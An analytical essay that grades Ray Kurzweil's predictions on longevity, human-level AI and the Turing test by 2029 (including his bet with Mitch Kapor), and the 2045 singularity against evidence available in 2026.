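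Software predictions can also fail because people don't want the result. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. Neither did, but a reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that both predictions seemed to come true in 2020, when the pandemic forced people apart. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person, and schools reopened their classrooms when they could. Kurzweil's error about remote teaching therefore had little to do with the pace of technology.

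### The date that keeps moving

Kurzweil has also predicted that medicine will advance fast enough to add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Longevity researchers call this point "longevity escape velocity", because ageing would then no longer bring death closer. People could still die from accidents, violence or infections. He has given several dates for it:

| Year of forecast | Expected date | Years ahead |
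|---|---|---|
| 2001 | By 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | By 2029 | 13 |
| 2026 | Around 2032 | 6 |

The first two dates are from Luu, who says that Kurzweil pushes the date back by more than a year per year. That was true between 2001 and 2016, when the date moved back 18 years in 15 years. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports the latest date, which is only three years later than the one Kurzweil gave a decade earlier. If he keeps to it, we will soon be able to test the forecast.

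In 1999 Kurzweil forecast a life expectancy above one hundred by 2019. That was more than twenty years too high for the United States, where life expectancy was about 79 and had recently been falling. The forecast had a weak basis. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, but Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up as they removed causes of early death, so it is a poor guide to how much longer people can live where those causes are already rare. Luu also finds that life expectancy since 1950 has risen roughly in a straight line or more slowly, with no sign of exponential growth.

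Kurzweil now bases his case on AI, arguing that medicine will start to improve at the speed of computing because computers can search millions of molecules for possible drugs and simulate how the body responds. Some of this work is under way, but Gefen reports that most efforts against ageing are still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research, and that many of them target particular diseases. However quickly AI designs a drug, finding out whether it lengthens people's lives takes years. Translation software improved visibly for years before it was good enough for conversation, but life expectancy has shown no comparable acceleration. It would have to rise about five times as fast as the American rate that Luu gives for 2001.

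## Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045

Kurzweil has moved his date for longevity escape velocity more than once, but he has kept 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He still held to both dates in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (itmania.hu).

### What he forecast for 2029

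In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that in 2029 computers would routinely pass what seem to be valid Turing tests, but people would still argue about whether machine intelligence equaled human intelligence in all its diversity. He also predicted that by 2019 there would be reports of computers passing the test, but that these would not satisfy knowledgeable observers because the judges were too unsophisticated or the interviews too short.

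An early false claim came in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims. This is a modest success for the 2019 chapter, because he had foreseen both the claims and the reasons to doubt them.

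Kurzweil repeated the 2029 date in 2005 and 2024, but he now expects the machine to be more capable. In the 2024 book, he writes that an AI able to pass the Turing test will go far beyond the best humans in most fields. It will have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since solving any maths problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his broader, repeated claim that machines will "do everything that any human being can do" before the decade is out.

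If a machine passed every text-based test but couldn't fix a leaking pipe, it would satisfy the 1999 forecast and fall short of the broader claim. A machine could also outdo people at nearly all intellectual work and still fail the test because nobody had trained it to imitate human slowness and gaps in knowledge. Anyone grading the forecast in 2030 will have to choose between these targets, and the 1999 wording is the fairest choice because Kurzweil wrote it first.

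### The argument in the 2024 book

Much of Kurzweil's case in the 2024 book is that other forecasters have moved towards his prediction. A 2018 survey of AI experts put human-level machine intelligence around 2060. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the consensus lay between the 2040s and the 2050s while he was writing early drafts. It reached 2029 by May 2022 and has since been as early as 2026, which he says puts him "technically in the slow-timelines camp".

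This probably exaggerates the shift, because the survey and the website seem to have asked different questions. The 2060 figure matches a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, published in 2018, which asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Kurzweil doesn't name the Metaculus question in his main text, but his dates fit the one about "weakly general" AI. That question requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do all of this and still be worse than people at most jobs. Forecasters had become more optimistic about harder milestones too, but they probably weren't predicting 2029 for human-level AI as Kurzweil defines it.

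Kurzweil also argues that people belittle each of AI's achievements. A task looks uniquely human until a machine can do it, and then it looks easy, so progress seems smaller than it was. This fairly describes how people reacted to chess and image captions. But people are sometimes right to change their minds, because some tasks, including chess, turn out to need less general intelligence than people had assumed. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss recent progress, but it doesn't support any particular date.

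On pages 54 to 58, Kurzweil names three gaps that remained between language models and people: contextual memory, common sense and social interaction. Contextual memory means keeping track of how the ideas in a long conversation or document fit together. It has improved a great deal, partly through the software around the models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

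Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of the levels in the same test, which is some evidence of common sense. However, learning the rules of an artificial environment is only part of knowing how everyday life works. Some people already spend hours a day talking to AI companions, but this is limited evidence of social skill because they want the conversation to work, unlike a Turing test judge who is trying to make it fail.

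### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002, *Bet 1*). The bet is still open.

Kurzweil published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours. The judges may not use AI to help them. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people.

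These conditions are far harder than those of the best-known recent experiments. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each participant chat with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a particular persona, and 36 percent of the time when they did not.

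| | Kapor bet | Jones and Bergen |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three, chosen by a committee that includes Kapor or his nominee | Students and paid online participants |
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes for both conversations together |
| To pass | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three people | Judges pick the machine at least about half the time |

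The experiments show that a language model can pass for a person in a short chat with an ordinary judge. An expert with two hours can return to earlier answers, teach the candidate something new and test whether it has learned it, or look for knowledge that no single person would have. The 2025 result is therefore the kind of pass that Kurzweil expected knowledgeable observers to reject.

The ranking rule may be too strict. If a machine were so convincing that the judges could only rank the candidates at random, it would satisfy the rule in 9 trials out of 16, or 56 percent, even with ties counting in its favour. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the machine must pass. If it had to pass all three, a perfect imitator would succeed only 18 percent of the time. The committee can settle this when it writes the detailed procedures. Kurzweil can also pay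 for extra sessions before 2029, but the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to hold more than two.

Kurzweil could therefore lose the bet even if his forecast is right. Another obstacle is that AI companies mostly sell assistants that are fast, knowledgeable and open about being machines, so someone may have to train a model specially to seem like an ordinary person for two hours. Even so, in September 2025, users of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the probability that he wins at 85 percent. Their median date for a similar event, an AI passing a long and adversarial test with informed judges, was April 2029, which implies a chance only somewhat better than even by the end of that year. The same users gave AI a 12 percent chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website before 2030.

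Outside the bet, Kurzweil allows himself more time. In the 2010 essay, he imagines an AI called Ramona that fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he argues that this would not make his forecast a failure. This amounts to grading the forecast "essentially correct" in advance. A four-year delay would be a small error in a forecast made thirty years ahead, but the grade depends on what he expects to happen soon, so he could award it to himself in 2030 before any machine had passed. A better rule, using the story's dates, would be to count the forecast as right if a machine passes by the end of 2029, a near miss if one passes by the end of 2033, and wrong after that.

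### The evidence by December 2026

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. If they are right, Kurzweil's 2029 prediction was about three years too late. But as AGI Society points out, neither man defined AGI, and researchers have no generally accepted test for it.

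The best evidence for Kurzweil comes from mathematics and programming. Within days of those statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says an internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Very few mathematicians could do anything comparable.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours when the answers are checkable, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, models would reach tasks of 2,000 hours, roughly a working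 year, in late 2028.

Progress is less impressive where answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gap matters for the 2029 forecast because developers train models for coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check, and they can't easily do the same for choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

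*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of something close to that skill. Models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best AI attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used only one human discovery, probably an unusually good one, since researchers rarely publish their failures. Still, the result shows that finding a promising idea is different from solving a famous problem that somebody else has stated.

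Ordinary office work falls somewhere in between. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best models scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over.

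AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR investigated this at the AI company Anthropic. According to the summary of its findings in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the increase is probably due to AI doing research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, before Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI. But outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also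 had several plausible interpretations.

Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records. They all answered in April and May 2026, before Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof, so they might give earlier dates now.

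The word "every" also makes the milestone much later, because a single profession that is hard to automate can delay it. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents asked about automating every occupation gave a median date more than seventy years later than those asked about every task, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The panel's dates are good evidence against the claim that AI will do everything a person can by 2029, but much weaker evidence against the 1999 forecast, which requires only a convincing two-hour conversation. AI in 2026 is already far better than people at some intellectual work and clearly worse at other kinds, which is roughly how Kurzweil described 2029.

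### The singularity by 2045

The singularity, as Kurzweil defines it, requires people to merge with superhuman AI as well as build it. He expects that during the 2030s nanotechnology will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The success of language models supports this forecast only in part. It makes AI worth connecting to more likely, and a powerful AI might help design the connection, but engineers would still have to build it and show that it was safe in people.

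Kurzweil writes that when the connection arrives, the artificial part of a mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Going from thousands to the millions he expects by 2045 takes ten doublings, or a little over thirteen years at the sixteen-month rate he gives for computing. Users who relied on that trend alone would need the connection by about 2032, but they could start later if they bought more computing each year. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as promising a larger gain, a billionfold by 2045, and the additional factor of a thousand would take another thirteen years at the same rate.

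Brain–computer interfaces are a long way from this. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, has put wireless chips in the brains of roughly a dozen people (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*), and paralysed patients have used them to control computers by thought. This remarkable medical achievement restores an ability the patients had lost, but it doesn't add to anyone's reasoning or memory.

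In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a company trying to develop a brain interface that doesn't require surgery. A user would inhale charged nanoparticles, and magnetic coils in a cap would control them to stimulate neurons or read neural activity. This is much closer to Kurzweil's vision than a surgical implant is, but Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up. It plans to offer medical uses first and a consumer product later. To reach the public by 2032, it would have to finish animal research, human trials and commercial development in six years.

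An older objection to Kurzweil has become weaker for 2029 but remains strong for 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises the argument of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045. The makers of language models got much further without one than his argument suggests. But the designers of a brain link do need to understand the brain, because they have to know which neurons to stimulate and what the signals mean.

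The economist John Quiggin made a related criticism in a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, which he republished in October 2026. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, complains that progress was rapid in computing and slow almost everywhere else, and that people were calling ordinary electronics with very small parts "nanotechnology". Some of the review has aged badly, since Quiggin noted that the chip industry's plans allowed for perhaps a hundredfold increase in computing power, and Kurzweil reports 11,200 times as much per dollar since then. Quiggin's doubts about nanotechnology, on which the 2045 forecast depends, have held up better.

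Quiggin is less dismissive of AI itself. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he says superintelligent agents could take over the economy, or AI could transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave most others largely unaffected. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible at the moment but says nobody can tell for sure.

Kurzweil's recent statements could make the 2045 forecast easier to satisfy. In November 2026 he told Fortune in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, and called this "a way of us expanding who we are". If using an external AI counts as expanding ourselves, the merger has already begun, but this is as loose a reading as counting phones in pockets as computers "embedded in clothing". That reading is inconsistent with the 2024 book, where he defines the singularity by a direct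 expansion of the brain. He also treated external devices as an obstacle at the Subsense event, where he said that phones slow our access to AI and that the aim was to merge them with the brain.

Even a working brain link might not settle whether the forecast had come true. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune also quotes, warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Kurzweil forecasts that people will multiply their own intelligence. If Schneider is right, that forecast could be false even if vastly more intelligent beings in 2045 remember having been us.
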